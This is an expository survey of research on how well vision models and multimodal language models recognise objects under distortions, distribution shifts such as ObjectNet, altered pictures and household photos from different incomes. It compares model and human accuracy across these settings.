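Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found a task on which the best models have caught up with people or passed them. Older tests of robustness add blur, noise or fog to ImageNet pictures, but models trained on web images have seen plenty of blurry and foggy photographs. Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online, each at five strengths:

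- **Mosaic** rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of them another picture of a similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes pieces of other images over it.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

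Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, chair and boat, so the task did not require any knowledge of breeds. They removed pictures that showed objects from more than one broad class. In a darkened laboratory, 19 students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had 2 more seconds to choose a class, with a bonus for good results. They gave 11,400 answers in total. The team also tested 58 vision models on the full set of distorted pictures, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample.

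The best model was much more accurate than the best person on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. The two were about equally accurate on the other three distortions, Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, although people beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. Most models, especially older ones such as the ResNets, were less accurate than people on Mosaic and Glitched.

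Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people probably understates the models' lead on three of the distortions, because luck raises the best person's score more than the best model's. Each person gave 600 answers, which is 20 for each of the 30 combinations of distortion and strength if they were spread evenly. If all 19 people could recognise half of the pictures, the luckiest would score about 70% on a set of 20. A model's score for each combination is based on 4,368 pictures, so luck adds very little to it.

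The LAION-C result may not carry over to ordinary vision. Li and colleagues chose the distortions and set their strengths so that either people or a standard model would be guessing at the highest level, and other distortions could have given a different winner. The underlying photographs also come from ImageNet's validation set, so the objects were in poses and places like those in the models' training data. A chair covered in stickers, for example, was still usually upright. A model could therefore do well on LAION-C and still have trouble with ObjectNet or with Ollikka's rotated objects.

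The models don't seem to solve the task the way people do, since their error consistency with people ranged only from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that the strongest models use many cues at once, including background details that a person would ignore. When they trained one large model on pictures with the same six distortions, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, so the distorted pictures evidently contain a lot of information that the model had not been using. The students had only two short warm-up rounds and might also have improved with more practice.

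## Whether more training data closes the gap

In 2020, extra training data seemed to do little for accuracy on shifted test sets such as ObjectNet. A year later OpenAI released CLIP, an image-text model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. On photographs from the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, CLIP got 72.3% right, compared with 32.6% for a supervised classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. The best image-text models of 2025 get 88% right when choosing among the 113 shared class names, and 79% when choosing among all 313 of ObjectNet's names. Most of the improvement probably comes from the variety of the training images. It is less clear whether models now handle unfamiliar pictures better or have just seen more pictures like those in the test.

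### Effective robustness

A model can do well on ObjectNet because it is good at recognising objects in general, or because it loses little accuracy when the photographs change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. Model A falls from 80% on a standard test to 75% on a shifted one, while model B falls from 90% to 76%. Model B scores higher on the shifted test, even though it loses 14 points to the shift and model A loses only 5.

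Their solution is to test many ordinary models on both sets and fit a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ImageNet, $\text{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta$ is the line's prediction. Taori and colleagues fitted the line only to standard models, those trained on just ImageNet's 1,000-class images with no technique meant to improve robustness. Before fitting it, they converted each accuracy $x$ to the logit scale, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the range near 100% much as $\Phi^{-1}$ does.

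CLIP makes a good example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared it with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%. An ordinary ResNet should lie close to the line, so its ObjectNet score of 32.6% can stand in for the line's prediction:

$$\rho(\text{CLIP}) = 72.3 - \beta(76.2) \approx 72.3 - 32.6 = 39.7 \text{ points}$$

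The true prediction may differ from the ResNet's score by a few points, which would hardly matter next to a difference of 40.

A technique can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers a model's accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted test set, but lowers it more on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted set that the technique produces. A useful technique should improve both kinds of robustness.

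### When one accuracy predicts the other

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most conditions were artificial changes such as added noise, but seven were natural shifts, which use unaltered photographs or video frames. For ObjectNet, they used only the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, compared the models' accuracy with their accuracy on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes, and let the models choose only among those 113 names.

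Among the 78 standard models, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy on the logit scale, and for nearly all of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy. Techniques designed to make models robust rarely raised their accuracy on natural shifts above the level predicted from their ImageNet accuracy. A model's accuracy on artificially corrupted images correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

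Training on much larger datasets helped somewhat, but not reliably. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

The team also trained networks on smaller portions of ImageNet's training images, from a half down to a thirty-second. These networks were less accurate but stayed on the ImageNetV2 line, as did networks trained on fewer classes. More images of the same kind therefore improve a model's accuracy on both test sets without making it more robust than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

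In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a straight line fit almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. The relationship was also linear for the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and for satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, methods that predate deep networks lay on the same line as modern ones. Changing a network's size, settings or training length moved it along the line but not off it.

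The linear pattern does not always hold. In one of Miller and colleagues' tests, models classified microscope images of breast tissue by whether they contained a tumour. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on images from a new one. The pattern was also weak for CIFAR-10 pictures with certain kinds of added noise. For photographs from wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

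ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50s got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 do little better than guessing on it. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. This sharp change comes from how the set was made, so rapid progress on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of progress on natural distribution shifts in general.

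A line fitted to past models also can't predict what a new kind of training will do. Nearly all of Taori's models were trained on ImageNet at some stage, including most of those that started with a larger dataset. CLIP, which wasn't trained on ImageNet, lies far above the line.

### ObjectNet scores since CLIP

CLIP learns to match each picture with its own caption rather than with those of other pictures. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a kettle" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the test's classes. Across the seven natural shifts, the CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets.

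*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of image-text models from Meta and compared it with CLIP's successors. The table combines the paper's figures with the two from 2021. The models chose among 1,000 names on ImageNet but only 113 or 313 on ObjectNet, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Model | ImageNet, 1,000 names (%) | ObjectNet, 113 names (%) | ObjectNet, 313 names (%) |
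|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (supervised classifier) | 76.2 | 32.6 | – |
| CLIP | 76.2 | 72.3 | – |
| BASIC | 85.7 | 82.3 | – |
| CoCa | 86.3 | 82.7 | – |
| LiT-22B | 85.9 | 87.6 | – |
| DFN-H+ | 84.3 | 79.6 | – |
| InternVL-C | 83.2 | 80.6 | 67.2 |
| EVA 18B+ | 83.9 | 83.6 | – |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| Perception Encoder (largest) | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |

Accuracy has risen faster on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The largest Perception Encoder is 9.2 points ahead of CLIP on ImageNet and 15.9 points ahead on ObjectNet. Increasing model size within the same family also improves ObjectNet accuracy more than ImageNet accuracy. Between the smallest and the largest Perception Encoder, ImageNet accuracy rises from 78.4% to 85.4%, and ObjectNet accuracy rises from 71.9% to 88.2%.

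ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how these models do on ObjectNet. DFN-H+ and the largest SigLIP 2 differ by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by 8.4 on ObjectNet. One possible reason is that DFN's developers selected its training images with a filter network. *SigLIP 2* (2025) points out that this network had been fine-tuned on ImageNet and two other common benchmarks, so it may have selected more pictures that resemble ImageNet's. Model size doesn't explain the differences. A Perception Encoder with 0.3 billion parameters in its image network scores 84.7% on ObjectNet, slightly more than EVA 18B+, which has 17.5 billion.

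The best supervised classifiers are still ahead of image-text models on ImageNet. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) reports 90.1% accuracy for EVA-02, a supervised classifier, and 85.0% for the largest SigLIP 2, an image-text model. Most recent ObjectNet scores are for image-text models, so it is harder to say how well today's best supervised classifiers do there.

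### The number of names to choose from

In 2019 Barbu and colleagues scored ImageNet classifiers on the overlap classes with all 1,000 ImageNet names available, and ResNet-152 got 29% right. Taori and colleagues and the later papers in the table allow only the 113 overlap names, which leaves a model fewer ways to be wrong. For example, it can't mislabel a photograph of a mug with one of the other 887 names.

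Bolya and colleagues also report scores on all 313 ObjectNet classes. Their largest model drops from 88.2% to 79.0%, and weaker models drop by more. The smallest SigLIP 2, for example, falls from 73.6% to 59.1%.

The test images change along with the list of names, so these falls can't be attributed to the longer list alone. The 113-name test uses only photographs of the overlap classes, while the 313-name test adds photographs of 200 other classes, which may be harder or easier to recognize. A researcher could isolate the effect of the list by scoring the overlap photographs twice, once with each set of names.

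A longer list of household objects also makes clutter a bigger problem, so some of the extra errors may be correct names for other things in the room.

### Images, captions or training method

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, any of which might explain its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive objective, which trains a model to match each image with the right partner.

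To test the effect of training on captions, researchers needed a set of images with both captions and class labels. They traced ImageNet training pictures back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The class name appears in this text for 94% of the images. They then trained one network to match the pictures with their text and another of the same design to predict the class labels.

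Both kinds of network followed roughly the same line on the shifted test sets, so training with captions added no robustness when the images were the same. Fang and colleagues also tried starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's trained CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The next experiment kept the varied images but removed most of the language. It used nearly 15 million Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection, on which CLIP-style training produces robust models. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the pictures alone to match altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the pictures' titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and used the matches as ordinary labels. This gave them about 1.7 million labelled pictures for the final stage of training, which used no language model.

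| Training on YFCC pictures | ImageNet (%) | Average on shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Pictures alone, then class labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet. YFCC and much of ImageNet come from Flickr, so the important difference may be how people selected the images. ImageNet's creators searched for object names and kept the images that crowd workers approved, while the YFCC subset only required an English title or description.

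A further experiment varied the wording of the test phrases in more than a hundred trials. Some phrases raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Another experiment examined the training objective, and several contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet pictures showed little or no effective robustness.

The evidence that captions don't explain CLIP's robustness is strong for small models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that CLIP models trained on the captioned ImageNet pictures are not robust. But these models are far less accurate than OpenAI's released CLIP. The best one trained on the original Flickr text got 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet. Captions might matter more at a larger scale, where a model can learn more from them. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still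 called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

The evidence that the number of images does not explain robustness is also indirect. Fang and colleagues rule it out because models trained on smaller samples of a training set fall on the same line. Those experiments used collections no larger than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues had warned that size might begin to matter only beyond that point. But a comparison between large models also suggests that size is not the explanation, since the Instagram networks were trained on a billion pictures, more than twice as many as CLIP, and were much less robust.

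### What training on ImageNet takes away

The Instagram networks also differed from CLIP in that their developers had fine-tuned them on ImageNet, continuing their training on its labelled pictures. To test how much this kind of adaptation matters, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image features fixed and trained a simple classifier on them with ImageNet's training images.

ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but ObjectNet accuracy fell by 3.8 points. That would leave ObjectNet accuracy at 66% to 69%, depending on which class names the original score used. The largest Perception Encoder also scores 85.4% on ImageNet, but it scores 88.2% on ObjectNet.

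Effective robustness fell by much more than 3.8 points, because a model with higher ImageNet accuracy should also do better on ObjectNet. To see how much, suppose that the line has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, so that the odds of a right answer grow by the same factor on both test sets. Going from 76.2% to 85.4% multiplies the odds on ImageNet by about 1.83. The line's prediction for ObjectNet then rises from 32.6% to

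$$\frac{1.83 \times 0.326/0.674}{1 + 1.83 \times 0.326/0.674} \approx 47\%$$

The adapted CLIP would be about 20 points above the line, half as far as before. If the line were steeper, this lead would be smaller.

Radford and colleagues found that, averaged over all seven shifts, the benefit almost entirely disappeared after adaptation. The gain in ImageNet accuracy carried over to ImageNetV2, which was built the same way, but to none of the other shifted sets. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that fine-tuned CLIP models lose some robustness but keep a significant amount. The two studies adapted the models differently and used different test sets, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Both suggest that heavy training on ImageNet makes a model rely more on regularities that hold mainly in ImageNet.

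A better training method can raise accuracy even when the images stay the same. Bolya and colleagues fixed a set of 2.3 billion captioned images and a computing budget, then changed one part of the training at a time. Five of the changes, including larger batches and sharper images at the end of training, raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points in total. The same five raised average accuracy across six test sets, one of which was ImageNet, by 5.0 points.

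Using a bigger model has much the same effect as these five changes. From the smallest Perception Encoder to the largest, ImageNet accuracy rises by 7.0 points and the six-set average by 13.4. The five changes therefore seem to be mostly general improvements rather than special gains in robustness. A sixth change was more specific to ObjectNet. Cropping the training images heavily, varying their brightness and colour, and mirroring them added 2.4 points there but only 0.7 on average.

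### How unfamiliar the test images still are

ObjectNet's photographs of knocked-over chairs and plates in bedrooms are unusual for a model trained on ImageNet. Billions of web pictures may include many like them. If so, the higher score of a model trained on those pictures would come from learning similar examples and would not show that it can handle new conditions.

Copies of test images in the training data do not explain CLIP's score. Radford and colleagues searched that data for near-duplicates of images from 35 test sets. The typical overlap was about 2%, and removing the duplicates changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. ObjectNet had no overlap, because its photographs became available only after OpenAI had collected the training data. Newer models may have trained on ObjectNet's pictures, since anyone could have reposted them after their release.

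A search for duplicates also misses pictures that are only similar. Li and colleagues measured how much two sets of distorted images differ from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They used a standard score that compares the average and the spread of image features, where 0 means no difference. An older test with blur, noise and fog scored about 40, and their own test, which uses distortions they invented, scored about 70. They also cite studies in which test sets of sketches and other artistic styles overlap with LAION's contents.

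*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) concludes that data overlap may explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. The paper also finds that CLIP was not robust to artificial changes or to images altered to fool it.

CLIP's results on handwritten digits show what can happen when a type of image is missing from the training data. CLIP recognizes printed text well, but its accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was only 88%, lower than that of a simple classifier working directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues looked for similar pictures in the training data and found almost none. They wrote that CLIP does little to fix the underlying weakness of deep networks and instead relies on training data so varied that few test images will be new.

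None of these studies makes an equally direct comparison for ObjectNet. Such a test would remove the training pictures closest to ObjectNet's in pose and setting, then retrain the model. If accuracy on ObjectNet fell much more than it did after removing the same number of random pictures, familiarity with similar pictures would explain much of the gain.

Adding video to the training data may narrow the gap. After training the Perception Encoder mainly on still images, Bolya and colleagues continued with 22 million captioned videos. ObjectNet accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.2%, while ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. In a smaller trial, training on videos paired only with their titles and descriptions raised ObjectNet accuracy by 1.3 points and slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy. Videos often show objects in use and from changing angles, which could explain the difference, but these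 experiments did not test this.

ObjectNet may also be losing its value as an independent test. Bolya and colleagues chose their training method partly by its average score on six test sets that included ObjectNet. Radford and colleagues admit that they checked full test sets repeatedly while developing CLIP. ObjectNet's licence forbids adjusting a model's parameters on its images, but developers can still choose designs by their ObjectNet scores. Recht and colleagues could check for this kind of overfitting to ImageNet because they had replicated its test set, but no one has built a second ObjectNet.

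Familiarity may be good enough for a household robot, which can still pick up a chair lying on its side if it recognises the chair only because its training data included thousands like it. A model has less familiarity to rely on when objects or conditions are rare online, so an 88% score on ObjectNet may be a poor guide to how well it will recognise them.

### The forecasts and the remaining gap

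Barbu and colleagues' 2019 suggestion that closing the gap would take new architectures has not held up so far. CLIP's developers trained both ResNets, a 2015 design, and vision transformers, a newer type of network. According to Fang and colleagues, that work showed that neither architecture nor model size affected CLIP's robustness. An old design can thus become robust when trained on different images.

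In 2020, Taori and colleagues made the more careful forecast that progress would need new algorithmic ideas and a better understanding of how training data affects robustness. They were right about the data. Even if captions add no robustness themselves, learning from them also counts as a new idea in practice, because it lets developers use hundreds of millions of pictures that no one has sorted into classes.

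When choosing from 113 names, the largest Perception Encoder misnames 11.8% of the overlap photographs, or about 2,200 of 18,574. ResNet-101 misnamed 67.4%. Seven people in a pilot test scored about 95% on ObjectNet, so the gap between models and people has shrunk from roughly 62 points to 7. With all 313 names, the gap is still about 16 points. These gaps are approximate because the people had a somewhat different task.

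Wrong labels account for a little of what remains. If 2.3% of the labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues estimated in 2026, the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs could be as high as 90.3%.

The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet is harder to measure. The model's 88.2% on ObjectNet is higher than its 85.4% on ImageNet, but only because it chose among far fewer names. A fair comparison would use ImageNet's pictures of the overlap classes and the same 113 names. Ordinary classifiers already get at least 90% right on ImageNet's pictures of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, though those classes are hard to mix up, so the best image-text models would probably score in the nineties on the overlap classes. That would leave a gap of a few points, perhaps as many as ten, compared with 40 to 45 for the models of 2019. The newest of these scores date from April 2025, so current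 models may have narrowed the gap further.

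## Multimodal language models tested as image classifiers

A multimodal language model answers in its own words, so scoring it on ImageNet requires deciding which class its answer refers to. Kisel and colleagues found in 2026 that such decisions can change a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. GPT-4o picked ImageNet's label 99.6% of the time when the alternatives were three random classes, but only 74.7% when they were all the other classes. Later in 2026, the best language models correctly answered 96% to 98% of a set of very easy questions on a single try. Most of the wrong answers on that test came from misreading a picture.

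### Three ways to pose the task

One ImageNet validation image was originally labeled "breakwater". Kisel's annotators found an albatross in it, and GPT-4o called the bird a seagull, which is not an ImageNet class. A supervised classifier trained on ImageNet could not give that answer, because it can only output ImageNet classes.

Kisel and colleagues gave language models the task in three ways:

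- **No list.** The model names the main object as specifically as it can, for example "golden retriever puppy".
- **Full list.** The prompt contains all 1,000 class names, and the model must return one of them.
- **Four options.** The model picks one of four class names, usually one correct label and three wrong ones.

Even with the full list in the prompt, models sometimes return a name that isn't on it. To avoid marking all such answers wrong, the team used a text encoder, which turns phrases into series of numbers that are similar when the phrases have similar meanings. Each of these answers counts as the class whose name has the closest numbers. The team scored answers given without a list the same way.

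The table shows accuracy on the original labels of 31,250 images from 625 classes, which exclude most wild animals.

| Model | Answers not on the list (%) | Full list, exact match (%) | Full list, nearest name (%) | No list, nearest name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

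Matching answers that weren't on the list to the nearest class name corrected between 31% and 44% of them. LLaVA-OneVision still did much better without a list, which suggests that it performs poorly when the prompt contains a thousand names.

Qwen3-VL's score without a list also depended on the text encoder and on whether the team first put the phrases into template sentences. The same answers scored anywhere from 57.7% to 68.7%. For each model, the team reported the result from the encoder that gave the highest score, which slightly favors the language models.

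Other details of the set-up had effects of similar size. On a sample of 625 images, asking for a class number instead of a name cut Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 64.2% to 48.0%. In another test, with ten images per request, GPT-4o scored 75.8% when the images came from random classes and 86.0% when they all came from one class, because models tended to give every image in such a request the same label.

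These choices help explain why earlier studies disagreed. In *Why are visually-grounded language models bad at image classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) found language models far less accurate than CLIP. When they gave the models a list of classes, they counted answers outside it as wrong, and when they gave no list, they looked for the exact class name in the answer. In *Revisiting MLLMs*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that newer language models roughly matched or outperformed CLIP-like models, but mostly on multiple-choice questions.

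### How the wrong options change the score

Kisel's team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on 625 images, one per class. They chose the three wrong options at random, by similarity of name, or from the classes that EVA-02 most often confuses with the right one. The last row of the table gives the score for the full list of classes, with exact matching.

| Wrong options | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen3-VL (%) | InternVL3.5 (%) | LLaVA-OneVision (%) |
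|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three random classes | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Three with similar names | 95.9 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 88.6 |
| Three that EVA-02 confuses | 90.7 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 |
| All 999 other classes | 74.7 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 42.6 |

The four models are within half a point of each other with random options, but GPT-4o leads LLaVA-OneVision by 32 points with the full list. Objects with similar names can be easy to tell apart in a picture. For example, the nearest names to "lens cap" include "swimming cap" and "shower cap".

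With random options, a model can match the label even when the label is wrong. A kayak labelled "canoe", for example, still looks more like a canoe than like a trumpet, a pizza or a bus. Kisel's annotators rejected the original label of 88 of the 625 images, 33 of which show no listed class. GPT-4o missed the original label on only two or three images on average, so it must have picked a rejected label at least 85 times. Its 99.6% accuracy therefore mostly measures whether it can rule out absurd answers.

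### Corrected labels and the ranking

On the original labels, GPT-4o trailed EVA-02 by 13.7 points, 76.4% to 90.1%. On the annotators' labels, the gap was 7.7 points, 82.4% to 90.0%. Excluding images with no listed class from the new scores widens the gap only slightly, to 8.0 points. Faulty labels had made GPT-4o look worse than it was. The later relabelling of all 1,000 classes showed the same effect for newer models.

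The ranking changed much less than the scores. The five language models ranked in the last five of 13 places on both sets of labels. The main change was that two versions of SigLIP 2, an image-text model, overtook the supervised classifier EfficientNetV2.

The models ranked very differently on 1,894 images where the annotators found one listed class, and it was not the original label. InternVL3.5 came first with 39.0% and GPT-4o second with 38.3%, while EVA-02 came twelfth with 26.8%. But this comparison relies on the annotators' most disputed labels, many of which they later changed.

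A small test with expert labels, using 159 images from four weasel-family classes, is more convincing. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% on the original labels to 84.3% on the expert's, and EVA-02's rose from 73.6% to 80.5%. The largest SigLIP 2 did best, rising from 67.9% to 91.8%. GPT-4o's lead over EVA-02 on the expert labels is only six images and could be due to chance. The language models were also given a corrected class name, "domestic ferret" instead of "black-footed ferret", whereas EVA-02 had already learned from the old labels.

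### When annotators saw GPT-4o's answers

Kisel's annotators saw GPT-4o's answers when they rechecked the 2,972 images whose original labels they had rejected. GPT-4o had given a valid answer that disagreed with the annotators' own first labels on about 1,520 of these images.

| Outcome of the second look | Images first given one label (%) | Images first given several labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer replaced the first label or labels | 34.1 | 5.7 |
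| Annotators added GPT-4o's answer to their own | 18.5 | 43.8 |
| Annotators kept their own and did not add GPT-4o's | 30.9 | 47.5 |
| Neither answer survived | 16.5 | 3.0 |

Annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the disputes, which is good evidence that a language model can help find mistakes that trained people missed. It isn't evidence that GPT-4o labels images better than they do, because the disputes cover only about 5% of the images in the relabelled classes, and the team chose them from the cases most likely to contain errors. When annotators had first given an image several labels, they added GPT-4o's answer in 43.8% of the disputes but replaced their own labels with it in only 5.7%.

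The case study can't confirm Volkov and colleagues' view that people and models label better together than either does alone. The annotators who saw the suggestions also decided which answers were right, and no one checked their decisions against an independent answer key.

### Easy questions about pictures

ImageNet tests only whether a model can identify an object. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind report by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026), tested 18 language models on simpler but more varied questions. For example, the models had to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them, and name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

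Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each made up of a seed question and three close variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, and models had no web search or code. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model got all four questions right in each of four tries, these models averaged 85.8%.

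Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path, and 23% miscounted objects. Only 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, so wrong answers were at least about twice as common on questions with a picture as on those without. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

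Few of these failures involve failing to recognise an object. A model that miscounts the mugs without steam may still recognise them as mugs, so it can score highly on ImageNet and still get the count wrong.

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Because questions were selected for failures, the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The screen is mild, though. If all five models had a 2% chance of error on each try, a question would still pass with probability $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$. Screening for failures also tends to let in questions with wrong answer keys, but Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed question correctly.

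*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual tasks that people find easy, produced much lower scores. The best of eight models answered 65.6% of the 2,876 questions correctly within three tries, and 27.5% of the counting questions. Tasks that people find easy evidently vary widely in difficulty for models.

### Everyday scenes and altered pictures

Models do better when they describe a scene in one sentence. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) used 100 everyday photographs from COCO and 100 film frames that show complicated social situations. For the human baseline, 20 online workers described each image and 50 others voted for the best description, which became the standard. The study then used text encoders to measure how close in meaning the models' sentences and the other human descriptions were to that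 standard.

Captioning models from 2017 to 2022 wrote much worse descriptions of the film frames than even the lowest-ranked human ones. Five multimodal language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, wrote descriptions about as good as the top-ranked human ones, and almost never missed or misnamed an important object or mentioned one that wasn't there.

The comparison may favour the language models somewhat. The encoders came from the makers of GPT and Gemini, and Murlidaran and Eckstein checked the encoders' scores against human ratings for only three of the older models. A one-sentence summary also seldom requires an exact count or position, which were the main weaknesses in Kelly's results.

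One remaining difference was that the models sometimes relied on different parts of an image than people did. Murlidaran and Eckstein tested this by covering about a third of each image at a time to see which part affected the description most. The measure is rough because they covered only three positions per image.

Smaller, openly available models still do worse on altered pictures. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to pictures from existing multiple-choice tests. On a test of general visual questions, strong darkening lowered nine models' scores by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. The worst alteration lowered one model's score by 33.9 points.

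That model, Molmo2-8B, scored 88.4% with the original pictures and 40.0% with no picture at all, because it could often work out the answer from the wording of the question and its options. The original pictures therefore added 48.4 points, and altering them removed 70% of that gain. Saxena and colleagues measured these drops against the models' own scores on unaltered pictures, so the drops don't show how far the models are from human performance.

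### Consistency across repeated tries and close variants

The best model in Kelly's test, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, with the same chance $p$ of a right answer every time, it would get all 16 answers in a family right with probability

$$p^{16} = 0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$$

Its actual score was 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in certain families. If they all fell in the remaining 7.6% of families, about ten of the 136, it would get $2.2/7.6 \approx 29\%$ of the answers in those families wrong.

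A model that always fails on the same few questions can have the same average accuracy as one that occasionally fails on any question. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would correct most of the occasional errors, but it would not help with questions that the model always gets wrong. Kelly's five best models solved every family at least once. The weakest of the 18 models also solved nearly every family at least once, but it solved only 18.6% of them every time.

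ImageNet scores can hide the same kind of inconsistency. Kisel's team ran GPT-4o 31 times on the same 625 images, using the setting meant to make its answers repeatable. The average accuracy was 74.69%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.19 points. If that interval is for the average of the runs, a single run typically differed from the average by about three images. That much variation would result if GPT-4o classified about 40 of the images correctly only half the time, because most of the changes between runs would cancel out in the total.

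People are not perfectly consistent either. Faisal reports that Kelly's human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, below the best models' scores, although they answered only the seed questions. To compare people with the models' 85.8%, researchers would have to ask the same people all four variants of each question, four times each.

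## Recognition in homes, on robots and across countries

People use object recognisers on whatever they have, in whatever light there is. Researchers have tested models on pictures from homes around the world, a robot's cameras, blind people's phones and wildlife cameras. Accuracy drops in all of these settings, by from about 10 percentage points to more than 50. The drops are real, though some of the errors in the best-known collection of household pictures come from labels that don't fit the objects. Models with higher ImageNet scores do much better in some uses and hardly any better in others.

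### Household objects across countries and incomes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things, taken in 264 homes in 54 countries. Each picture comes with the country and the household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues ran six systems on 20,455 of these pictures from 117 classes. Five were commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and the sixth was a ResNet-101. Human annotators judged whether any of a system's top five guesses matched the label.

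All six systems did worse on pictures from poorer homes. Their average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 points lower for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for pictures from the United States. Microsoft's guesses for soap in a Nepalese home, for example, included cheese, bread and cake.

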